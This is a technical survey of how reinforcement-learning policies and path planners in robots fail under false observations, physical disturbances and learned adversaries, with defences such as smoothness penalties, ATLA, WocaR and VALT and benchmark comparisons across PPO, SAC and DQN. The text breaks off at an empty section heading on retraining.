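# Characteristic Weaknesses of Reinforcement-Learning Policies and Planners in Robots

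## Policies, planners and what can go wrong with them

Robots that move on their own mostly use two kinds of algorithm, policies and planners, to turn sensor readings into motion. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. A planner works out a sequence of future positions, actions or tasks before the robot carries it out. Engineers train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, or by having the network imitate demonstrations. Planners search a map, solve an optimisation problem, use a learned model of the world or write out a list of tasks. Policies and planners both sometimes fail. Some failures require an attacker, but others happen without one, and many result from how the algorithm computes its answer.

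### An arm fetches a cup

A robot arm with seven joints stands beside a kitchen counter and is told to fetch a cup. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into layers: perception, decision and reasoning, behaviour planning and control, and the physical environment around them.

Perception software uses the camera image and the arm's seven joint angles to estimate where the cup is and what is near it. A task planner breaks the instruction into steps: open the gripper, grasp the cup, lift it, bring it over. Older task planners derive the steps from symbols and logical rules, and many newer ones get them from a language model. For each step that involves reaching, a path planner looks for a route along which no part of the arm, including the elbow, hits anything. Some path planners search among possible postures, while others start with a rough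 trajectory and improve it by numerical optimisation. A controller then turns the route into motor commands many times a second. One widely used kind of controller, model predictive control (MPC), itself plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again.

A learned policy can replace most of this chain. It takes in the image and the joint angles and outputs the next small movement, without producing a route that an engineer could inspect. Planning with a world model falls between the two designs. A network predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions, and a planner uses these predictions to test many series before the arm moves.

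Robots often combine several algorithms. The four-legged robot that Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* found its overall route with A*, a map-search algorithm, and used a second planner to adjust the route around nearby obstacles. Combining algorithms makes it hard to tell which component caused a failure. Ma and colleagues argue that small errors grow as they pass from perception to action and back, because the layers rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. If the estimate of a cup's position is a centimetre off, the gripper nudges the cup, the next image shows a tilted cup, and a policy whose demonstrations never included tilted cups has to act on it. The cup may then fall to the floor even though no component failed badly.

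### What a policy computes

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a reward R. For the arm, a state lists the joint angles, the cup's position and whether the gripper holds the cup. An action is a small change to the joints and the gripper. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, including the chance that the cup slips. The reward might be 1 when the cup leaves the counter and 0 at every other step.

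The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that lifts the cup after 50 steps collects a return of about 0.61, and one that needs 100 steps collects 0.37, so the faster policy scores higher even though both lift the cup. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A value function estimates this return. V(s) is the expected return if the robot follows its policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy.

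Algorithms use these estimates differently. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q and always takes the action with the highest estimate, so an estimation error causes a wrong movement whenever it changes which action ranks first. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, and actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, describes two algorithms that are common in robotics. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from trajectories of the current policy and uses clipping to limit how much an update can gain by changing action probabilities. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can also reuse older experience, and it trains two critics to keep its value estimates from getting too high.

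The arm's policy receives a camera image rather than the state itself, which a textbook policy would receive. Behzadan and Munir model the image as the true state plus noise, so anyone who controls the noise can control part of the policy's input without touching the cup.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate and needs no reward. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic form, in which engineers record pairs of observation and action from a demonstrator, then adjust the network until the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's is small. The training objective has no term for what happens after the action.

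### What a planner computes

A path planner for an arm works in configuration space, the set of all joint positions the arm can take. For an arm with seven joints, a configuration q is a list of seven angles, so the arm's whole posture is one point in a seven-dimensional space. Every object on the counter rules out the postures in which the arm would hit it. Because a gripper can hold a cup from many sides, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, write the goal as a region containing every configuration that puts the gripper in an acceptable pose. The planner must find a collision-free path from the starting configuration to one of these.

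If each joint of a seven-joint arm can take 100 values, the arm has 10^14 possible postures, and testing them all at a million collision checks a second would take more than three years. Planners for arms therefore usually pick postures at random and connect the ones that are free of collisions. Planning for a wheeled robot on a flat map involves only two or three dimensions, so a systematic search such as A* is practical.

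Optimisation-based planners start from a whole trajectory and push it downhill on a cost function. In Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, the planner minimises

w_d·J_d(x) + w_c·J_c(x, a)

where x describes the trajectory, J_d penalises jerky or awkward motion, J_c penalises closeness to obstacles, the weights w set the balance, and a holds the positions of the obstacles. The robot chooses x and has no say over a. Anyone who can move an obstacle can therefore reshape the function that the planner is trying to minimise.

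Planners and policies also behave differently when there is no good solution. A planner can report that it found no path, but a policy keeps producing movements unless someone builds in a way to signal failure. Tang and colleagues found that when obstacles blocked the task, their path planners typically returned a failure, while learned policies slowed near the obstacle, drifted into it and got stuck or began to oscillate.

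### Four sources of failure

If the cup falls, one possible cause is a false input. The kitchen has not changed, but the sensor data, or the map that the software builds from it, no longer matches the kitchen. Szvoren and colleagues created such a mismatch by writing an obstacle into a navigating robot's cost map, the grid that records where driving is penalized or forbidden. The robot steered around the obstacle even though the floor was clear. A change to what the robot senses is usually called an observation attack.

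Physical changes to the robot or its surroundings differ from false inputs because the sensor readings may be accurate. For example, someone might slide a box into the arm's way or bump its elbow. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a trained opponent beat other learned policies through its own behaviour in the shared environment, and the victims did better when they could not observe the opponent's position. Tampering with the motors also belongs in this category, because the resulting movement is no longer the one the algorithm chose. A printed sticker on the cup is a borderline case. It is a physical object, but it causes failure through the image without changing the geometry of the task, so the failure resembles one caused by a false input.

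Faults can also enter during training and show up later. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. False GPS signals during training produce wrong rewards, and the resulting policy navigates badly afterwards even on good data. They also describe tampering with the experience memory, the store of past transitions on which many algorithms train. Training can also produce faults without an attacker. If the arm's reward counts the cup as lifted whenever the gripper hides it from the camera, training can yield a policy that hides the cup.

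The remaining errors are those an algorithm makes on correct inputs, after clean training, with nobody attacking it. Vemprala and Kapoor ran a planner for quadrotor drones through 100 trials in a dense field of obstacles, with default settings and no adversary. It had collisions in 16 trials. When they raised the weight on collisions, it had none. Any damage by an attacker has to be measured against the baseline of ordinary failures like these.

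Security research has tended to study some of these sources and safety research the others. Behzadan and Munir point out that a policy proven safe can still steer into a collision if someone alters its sensor readings, because the proof assumes the readings are correct.

### What an attacker knows and may change

Researchers who test attacks specify how much the attacker knows about the target. Kalra and colleagues use three levels. A white-box attacker has the trained model's parameters and can compute which change to the input would do most harm. A grey-box attacker knows the type of algorithm and the network's architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of these. Grey-box and black-box attackers usually train a similar model, compute an attack on it, and rely on that attack also working on the real target, which it often does. Behzadan and Munir report that in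 their earlier experiments with DQN, more than 70% of the altered inputs transferred from one policy to another.

Papers use these labels differently. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) include under "black-box" an attacker who knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacks only the random starting point of the training run. Kalra and colleagues would call this grey-box. The scale fits classical planners poorly, since A* is public and has no trained parameters to steal. For these planners, the attacker's knowledge of the situation matters instead. Szvoren and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the map, the robot's position and its goal.

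The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. Huang and colleagues worked with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that a budget of 0.001 often cut a game-playing policy's score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8 bits erases a change that small, so the attacker must already be inside the software, altering values just before they reach the network. Such small changes do damage because each input has 28,224 values and the attacker can push every one in the harmful direction. Kalra and colleagues allowed 16/256, or 0.0625, which is more than sixty times as much, so the performance drops in the two experiments are hardly comparable.

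For physical attacks, the budget can instead limit the number, size and position of objects. Tang and colleagues allowed at most five boxes, each five centimetres along an edge, and kept them ten centimetres away from both the start and the goal.

### From image classifiers to planners

Attacks that make small, calculated changes to an input began in image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Policies that act on images use much the same networks. In early 2017 Behzadan and Munir showed that the attacks also worked on such policies, as did Huang and colleagues in separate work. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* followed in May 2017 with experiments on the game Pong. All this early work used video games, where a wrong action loses points.

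Researchers began studying attacks on planners later than attacks on learned policies. Vemprala and Kapoor's attack dates from November 2020, and they noted that earlier research on autonomous systems had mostly targeted perception systems. In 2026, Tang and colleagues still described research on attacks against arm planners as sparse, and named one close predecessor, a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues. Some claims about planners therefore rest on one or two experiments, compared with nearly a decade of experiments on learned policies.

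### When the algorithm is to blame

A weakness is specific to an algorithm if it follows from how the algorithm computes its answer, and if another algorithm given the same task and inputs does not share it to the same degree. Without that comparison, the proposed mechanism is only a plausible explanation, and a difference between algorithms may be an accident of the particular models if no mechanism explains it.

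Existing surveys don't help much in applying this test. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500 papers by the layer of the robot where the problem starts. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a heading for algorithm-specific failures, but the only comparison under it is between language models and models that handle both images and language. An engineer can't use either arrangement to determine whether a different planner in the same robot would have handled the situation.

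Vemprala and Kapoor come closer. They trace the failures to iterative optimisation itself, since an obstacle in the wrong place can make the cost function slow or treacherous to descend, and they found the effect in two planners with three different solvers. In a control where a second robot moved in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal in 90% of trials, compared with 10 to 16% when the second robot's positions were chosen adversarially and the planners kept their default settings. The failures therefore come mostly from the choice of positions rather than the mere presence of another robot. Vemprala and Kapoor suggest that planners that do not iterate would resist the attack, but they did not test one, which leaves the second condition open.

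Several things can make a weakness look specific when it is not, or hide a specific weakness. The most common is a low success rate before the attack. Among the five imitation algorithms that Kalra and colleagues compared, one moved a can in 2% of attempts normally and 1% under attack, but such a small drop from so low a starting point is not evidence of robustness. In reinforcement learning, *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives PPO robustness scores above 1.0 under several attacks on a simulated moon landing, but warns against taking them at face value because the PPO policy performed near the level of random play before the attacks.

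A weak attack can also make a policy look more robust than it is. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) tested a policy for the game RoadRunner that its developers had trained to resist interference. The policy still scored above 10,000 under older attacks, but a stronger attack with the same budget reduced its score to somewhere above 1,000. Running one strong attack on every policy does not solve the problem. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that the attacker's best settings differ from one policy to the next, so an algorithm can look more robust than its rival only because the experimenters tuned the attack on the rival. To allow for these differences, the paper used 6 to 14 times as many configurations as earlier work.

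Policies built from the same parts may share weaknesses. All five imitation algorithms in Kalra and colleagues' comparison process images with the same type of network, ResNet-18. When an attack on one algorithm also defeats another, the reason may be the shared image encoder or similar behaviour on the task. Kalra and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Li and colleagues see a wider problem, because many robots now build on a few standard image encoders and inherit their weaknesses.

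Finally, the task may have become impossible. With Tang and colleagues' five boxes, three path planners and two learned policies all had zero successes, a result that mostly reflects the boxes rather than the planners or policies. But each path planner had only one five-second attempt, and failing to find a path in that time does not prove that none exists. Szvoren and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making sure that their false obstacle never blocked every route. Their robot still arrived late, but the fault lay in its map, since A* had found a correct way around the obstacle marked there.

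## False observations and reinforcement-learning policies

The false obstacle that delayed Szvoren and colleagues' robot was large enough for a person to spot on the map. Learned policies can fail because of much smaller errors, spread across an image or a list of joint readings so that no single value looks wrong. How an attacker finds such an error depends partly on how the training algorithm represents the choice of action.

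### Flipping a deep Q-network's choice

Because a DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, an attacker only has to change which action ranks first. If a₁ is the best action for an image x and a₂ is the runner-up, the gap between them is

g(x) = Q(x, a₁) − Q(x, a₂)

The gradient of g gives, for each pixel, how fast the gap grows as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction that shrinks the gap. To first order, the gap closes when

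ε = g(x) / Σᵢ |∂g/∂xᵢ|

An 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the mean absolute gradient is 0.0005 per pixel, the absolute gradients add up to 3.528. To close a gap of 0.02, the attacker needs ε = 0.02 / 3.528, or about 0.0057, which is 1.4 grey levels out of 255. Random noise of the same size changes the gap far less, because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. If all the gradients are equally large, shifting each pixel up or down by ε at random typically moves the gap by only 1/84 as much.

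Video-game DQNs usually receive the last four frames together, a total of 28,224 values. With the same gap and mean gradient, changing each value by about 0.36 of a grey level would be enough. These are first-order estimates, and a real network's gradient changes with the image, so the true threshold can be higher or lower.

A single flip may do little harm. If the value estimates are right, a gap of 0.02 means that taking the second-best action once lowers the return by 0.02. The attacker does serious damage by causing flips repeatedly, or by overcoming a larger gap so that the robot takes a much worse action.

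### Continuous actions and the critic

Most robot policies output continuous quantities such as joint torques, so an attacker cannot simply change which of a few actions ranks highest. PPO's network usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the robot draws its action. A false observation shifts that mean, and the attacker has to work out which shifts are harmful.

PPO's critic is a poor guide for an attacker choosing false observations, because it estimates only V(s), not the value of individual actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, point out that a false observation with a low V resembles a bad situation, but the policy's response to it may still be a good action in the real situation. They propose two attacks that avoid this problem. The maximal action difference attack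 (MAD) picks the false observation that moves the action furthest from the original, in any direction. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic on data from running the finished policy, then uses it to find harmful actions.

Off-policy actor-critic methods such as SAC already have a critic of the kind an attacker wants. Their critic estimates Q(s, a), so someone with a copy of it can search the permitted false observations ŝ for the one that minimises

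Q(s, π(ŝ))

Here the policy π acts on the false observation ŝ, and the critic scores the resulting action in the true state s. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is a similar method with a deterministic policy, and its critics would give an attacker the same information. The attack works only as well as the critic, though, and a badly trained critic can mislead the attacker.

The main comparison of these methods does not test TD3, leaving that to future work. The closest evidence is on its predecessor, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the strongest attack cut DDPG's score from 3,302 to 606 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 1,487 to 142 on Ant, a simulated four-legged one.

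### Early experiments on video games

In 2017 Huang and colleagues compared DQN with two methods that learn action probabilities directly. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, limits how far each update can change the policy. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains on experience from several copies of the agent running in parallel. The researchers attacked policies for four Atari games with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction.

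All three kinds of policy lost much of their score, and DQN was the most susceptible, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison is fairer than many later ones because all the policies used the same network architecture, but it included at most three policies for each game and algorithm, and the attack had to be adjusted for DQN. A DQN's choice of action stays constant as the input changes until it suddenly flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the hard choice with smooth action probabilities when computing the attack. They also tried changing a few pixels by large amounts, and in one Pong example the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

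Zhang and colleagues later tested a stronger attack, which used ten gradient steps and changed each pixel by at most one grey level (1/255). It reduced a DQN's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. On Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road, the score fell from 34 to 0. The small threshold in the worked example is therefore realistic for these games.

### Why the worst attack is a learning problem

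FGSM and its multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), are usually used to spoil one decision at a time, an approach that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls myopic. Suppose an attacker wants a robot arm to knock over a cup. A myopic attacker disturbs the arm as much in mid-air, where a small error is harmless, as beside the cup. An attacker who plans ahead can accept a harmless movement now if it brings the elbow to where the next error will matter.

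Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives this setting a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which consists of

(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

S, A, R, p and γ are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The model adds B(s), the set of observations that an adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. This set usually contains every observation that differs from s by at most ε in each value. The adversary ν chooses ν(s) from B(s), the policy acts on ν(s), and the next state depends on the true state s and the policy's action. The model doesn't cover physical pushes, because they change s itself.

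Now fix the policy π. From the attacker's side, the policy and the world together form one environment with unchanging rules. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation ŝ. The next state then follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

and the attacker receives the robot's reward with its sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the false observation is the attacker's action, so finding the worst attack is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Under that attack, the robot's expected return satisfies

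V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

A myopic attack that only changes the current action ignores the last term, γ·V(s′), which is the discounted value of the state the robot reaches next. Using Q(s, a) accounts for some of these later consequences, but an ordinary critic estimates Q as if later observations will be accurate, even though the attacker will keep falsifying them.

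Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the result in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by training a neural network with PPO to attack another policy, a method later papers call SA-RL. One target was a PPO policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings. Attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.15, or about 15% of its usual spread. The policy scored 7,117 undisturbed, 5,761 under an attack guided by its critic and 1,836 under MAD. Under the learned attack it scored −660, because it ran backwards.

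A tester who used only the critic attack would have reported that the policy kept 81% of its score. Even random noise did slightly more damage, leaving a score of 5,486. SA-RL only has to run the policy and record the rewards, so it doesn't need the policy's parameters. It is not guaranteed to find the worst case, because the attacker is a neural network with limited training. A measured score under attack is therefore an upper limit on the policy's worst-case score.

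SA-RL is much harder to train on images, because the attacker has to learn a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* divides the work between two parts in an attack called PA-AD. A "director" uses reinforcement learning to learn which way to push the policy's action probabilities, at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. An "actor" then uses gradients to compute the image change that pushes them furthest in that direction. However, PA-AD needs access to the policy's parameters.

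### Weaknesses without a neural network

Some of the weakness remains even when the policy is a simple table. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues computed the best route through a small grid with a goal and several traps, without using a neural network. An adversary that could misreport the robot's position by one cell repeatedly sent it into a trap, although the robot's policy was optimal for accurate readings.

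A different policy, with eight internal memory states, nearly eliminated the problem. A solver had computed it for that particular adversary. The original policy failed because it had been optimised for exact positions and used only the latest reading. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to crossing a valley in fog. A short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but a traveller who can't see well should take the wider one, even if they walk steadily.

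The 2020 theory also shows that a policy that sometimes acts at random can do better under attack than any deterministic policy, at least in some states. DQN and TD3 normally act deterministically, which could be a disadvantage. However, the proof relies on a specially constructed three-state example and does not show how much this matters for a robot.

### Training policies to resist

Simple attempts to defend a policy by attacking it during training work badly. When Zhang and colleagues used a critic attack on half of PPO's training steps, the policy's score on Hopper with undisturbed observations fell from 3,167 to 174. Three other approaches have done better.

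**Smoothness regularisation** adds a penalty to the training objective when a permitted false observation could substantially change the action. For PPO, the penalty grows with the largest possible shift in the mean action. For DQN, it applies when a false observation could bring another action's value close to or above the best action's value. With this penalty, Zhang and colleagues' DQN kept its perfect score of 21 on Pong at the budget that had previously reduced its score to −21. On Freeway, it kept 23.7 of 33.9 points.

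A theorem supports the approach by showing that the loss from any attack is at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and D is the largest change in action probabilities that a false observation can cause. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it tells an engineer something new only if D is below about 0.005. The theorem is a reason to make policies smoother, but it rarely gives a usable guarantee. Too much smoothness also makes the robot clumsy. In the 2021 experiments, the heaviest penalty cut the undisturbed score on Hopper to 1,436, and no setting matched the robustness of a policy trained against a learned attacker.

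In **alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA)**, Zhang and colleagues alternate between training such an attacker against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed attacker. This can teach the policy to prefer the wide bridge, which a smoothness penalty alone doesn't do. The attacker needs its own experience, so training takes about twice as many steps. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD as the attacker. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), neither method has a DQN version because alternating training would be resource-intensive there.

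**Worst-case value estimates** avoid training a separate attacker through its own trial and error. WocaR, the method that *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* introduces, trains an extra critic for the return the robot can expect if an adversary falsifies every later observation:

Q_w(s, a) = r + γ · E[min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q_w(s′, π(ŝ′))]

The policy then learns to improve a mixture of its normal value and this worst-case value. WocaR has versions for PPO and DQN, but when Nakanishi and colleagues adapted it to SAC, training collapsed on all four tasks as they increased the attack budget. They suspect that the worst-case values kept falling because the policy never acted on false observations during training.

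Their own method, virtual alternative training (VALT), builds an attacker from SAC's critic without extra steps in the simulator. This is possible because the attacker's value is the robot's value with the sign reversed. One version, VALT-EPS, searches for the worst false observation with two gradient steps. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce false observations, with higher probability for those that lead to worse actions. In both versions the policy practises on these observations. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed that practice from VALT-EPS, its undisturbed score on Ant fell from 6,251 to 3.

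### What robustness costs

Nakanishi and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, a walking biped. For each method, they took the median policy from eight training runs and tested it with random noise, gradient attacks and learned attackers. To find the strongest learned attacker against a policy, they trained about seventy with PPO and several with SAC. The table gives training steps and undisturbed scores for HalfCheetah, then the lowest average score under any attack for each robot. Most of the policies trained with ATLA or VALT also had a smoothness penalty.

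| Training method | Steps (millions) | Undisturbed, HalfCheetah | Worst, HalfCheetah | Worst, Hopper | Worst, Walker2d | Worst, Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 5 | 5,917 | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5 | 5,613 | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| PPO, ATLA | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PPO, PA-ATLA | 10 | 5,137 | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
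| PPO, WocaR | 2 | 4,388 | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC | 1 | 10,985 | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC, learned PPO attacker | 6 | 7,487 | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| SAC, VALT-EPS | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| SAC, VALT-SOFT | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

Standard SAC has by far the best undisturbed score on HalfCheetah, 10,985, but falls to −51 under the strongest attack. VALT-EPS still scores 4,647 under its strongest attack, and its training takes no more simulator steps than SAC's. However, its undisturbed score is 45% lower than SAC's, so it could be a poor choice for a robot whose sensors nobody can tamper with.

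The trade-off also depends on how much of its training experience the policy collects under attack. On HalfCheetah, VALT-SOFT without the smoothness penalty scored 6,100 undisturbed and 3,329 in the worst case when it collected all its experience under attack. It scored 7,782 and 2,660 when it collected half that way, and 9,083 and 1,290 when it collected none.

Robust training doesn't always lower normal performance. On Ant, VALT-SOFT scored 6,719 without disturbances, slightly more than SAC's 6,583, and its scores varied much less from episode to episode. In the 2020 experiments, a smoothness penalty raised PPO's undisturbed score on a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624.

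Even without an attacker, uniform random noise within the same budget reduced SAC's score from 10,985 to 6,411 on HalfCheetah and from 6,583 to 996 on Ant. PPO lost only about 4% on HalfCheetah and 1% on Ant. SAC may have found faster movements that leave less room for error, but the study didn't test this explanation. SAC still beat PPO on HalfCheetah under random noise, so random sensor noise would be little reason to choose PPO for that task.

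Adding noise during training can help a policy cope with false observations. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which testers can disturb a policy's observations, its actions or the environment. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to HalfCheetah's observations, scores fell quickly as the noise increased, particularly when the policy had trained without it. Policies trained without noise did worse partly because their training data gave them no experience of imperfect sensors.

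The critic's role is more complicated than the theory suggests. Against standard SAC on HalfCheetah, the critic attack reduced the score to 3,424, while MAD, which doesn't use the critic, reduced it to 3,288. Against VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah and Ant, however, the critic attack was the strongest. VALT trains the critic to anticipate false observations, which seems to make it more useful to attackers too. When Nakanishi and colleagues left the adversary out of the critic's training on Ant, VALT-EPS's score under the critic attack rose from 1,487 to 3,462. But a learned attacker reduced this version's score to 1,155, and the same change to VALT-SOFT lowered its score under the critic attack.

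### Can PPO, SAC and DQN be ranked?

*RoAd-RL* is one of the few benchmarks that test all three. It covers LunarLander, a simulated moon landing with eight readings, and Highway, a driving task with 25. The tests combine three gradient attacks, at budgets from 0 to 0.05, with filters that clean up observations before the policy receives them. A policy's score is its average return over these budgets divided by its undisturbed return, so a score of 1.0 means the attack made no difference.

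On LunarLander without a filter, DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. SAC scored 0.967 and 0.590, so which of them looks more robust depends on the attack. The attack limits also differ, because DQN's applies to each of the eight readings separately, while SAC's applies to the length of the whole change. DQN's attacker could therefore make a change up to 2.8 times as long.

PPO scored 1.28 under FGSM and 1.43 under PGD, but these scores above 1 are misleading because the policy was close to random play. Small disturbances sometimes acted like helpful random exploration, and dividing by a poor undisturbed return made the gain look large. The same effect probably explains why a filter that clips unusual readings gave PPO a score of −16.6 under FGSM but DQN only −0.45. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every filter, possibly because the policy hardly used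 its observations. The benchmark doesn't rule this out.

Filters can also make a policy perform worse. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's LunarLander score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On Highway, where FGSM had almost no effect on SAC, the same filter lowered its score from 1.002 to 0.541. A filter meant to detect and replace suspicious observations lowered it to 0.153.

These experiments don't support a general ranking of the algorithms. Huang and colleagues found DQN weaker than two on-policy methods, but they used single-step attacks on video games, and *RoAd-RL* includes no learned attackers. Nakanishi and colleagues compared standard PPO and SAC more thoroughly and found that the order changes with the robot. Under the strongest attack, SAC did much better than PPO on Hopper, worse on Ant, and about the same on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result may be partly due to the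 increased randomness of SAC's actions, which Nakanishi and colleagues used on that robot alone to stabilise training.

The most robust method also varies by task. VALT-EPS did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC with a smoothness penalty did best on Walker2d, and PPO with a smoothness penalty did best on Ant. On HalfCheetah, changing how SAC trains raised its worst score from −51 to 4,647, while standard SAC and standard PPO differed by only 77 points.

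## Disturbances and opponents that defeat trained controllers

A push, a weak motor or another robot in the way can make a policy fail even when its sensor readings are accurate. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots, whose failures are easy to recognise because the robots fall over.

### Training on random disturbances

Engineers usually train walking policies in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then copy them to the real robot. Since no simulator matches reality exactly, they use domain randomisation, in which the training program draws friction, body mass and other properties at random from chosen ranges, adds noise to the sensor readings and pushes the robot at random. A policy that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real robot. But training maximises the average return over the random draws, so a rare combination that topples the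 robot has little influence on the policy.

Random pushes rarely produce a well-timed sequence of small disturbances. Suppose a robot falls only if ten successive pushes each come from one particular direction out of eight. Independent random pushes would match that sequence about once in 8^10, or 1.1 billion, attempts. In practice many similar sequences would also topple the robot, so the odds are better, but they still shrink quickly as the sequence gets longer. Random pushes also tend to cancel one another out. A constant push doesn't cancel out, but the robot can compensate by leaning against it.

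### A learned attacker against a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network to find such sequences for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They used PPO to train this attacker against a fixed policy, as in the learned observation attacks. The attacker receives a penalty for every step the robot survives, and small rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints.

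An attacker trained on the reverse of the walking policy's reward made the robot track its commanded speed badly and use more torque, but did not make it fall, because a fall would have ended the penalties for walking badly. The researchers also limited how sharply the attacker's output could respond to its input. Without that limit, the output jumped between extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do.

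The first target was a simple policy that had no information about the terrain and walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The attacker could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. The attacker toppled the robot every time. Four standard tests with the same force limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials. These tests used a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and impacts lasting 0.2 seconds.

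Some of the attacker's advantage may come from speed, since it could change its push at every control step, but a contest with human attackers suggests that speed is only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and part of the steering. Three succeeded, and the robot survived their attacks for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An automated attacker that could change its output only five times a second, and could not see the joint readings, toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds.

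The second target was a much stronger policy, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments. It has a memory and 208 measurements of terrain height, and it rarely failed in the field. The attacker had to stay within these limits:

| What the attacker changes | Largest change |
|---|---:|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
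| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s |
| Measured roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds. The 3° limit is realistic because motion-capture measurements showed orientation errors of almost 3° while a robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

Within these limits, an attacker could topple the robot by combining any two of commands, orientation errors and forces, but not by using only one of them. An engineer who tests one kind of disturbance at a time could therefore approve a controller that fails when two occur at once.

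On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality with orientation errors of up to 3°, but stayed upright in both when the errors were limited to 2°. The experimenters stopped the real 3° trial early to protect the hardware. Ordinary errors can be as large as those in the attack, but they seldom come in an order that makes the robot fall, which would explain the policy's good record in the field.

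### Retraining on the failures

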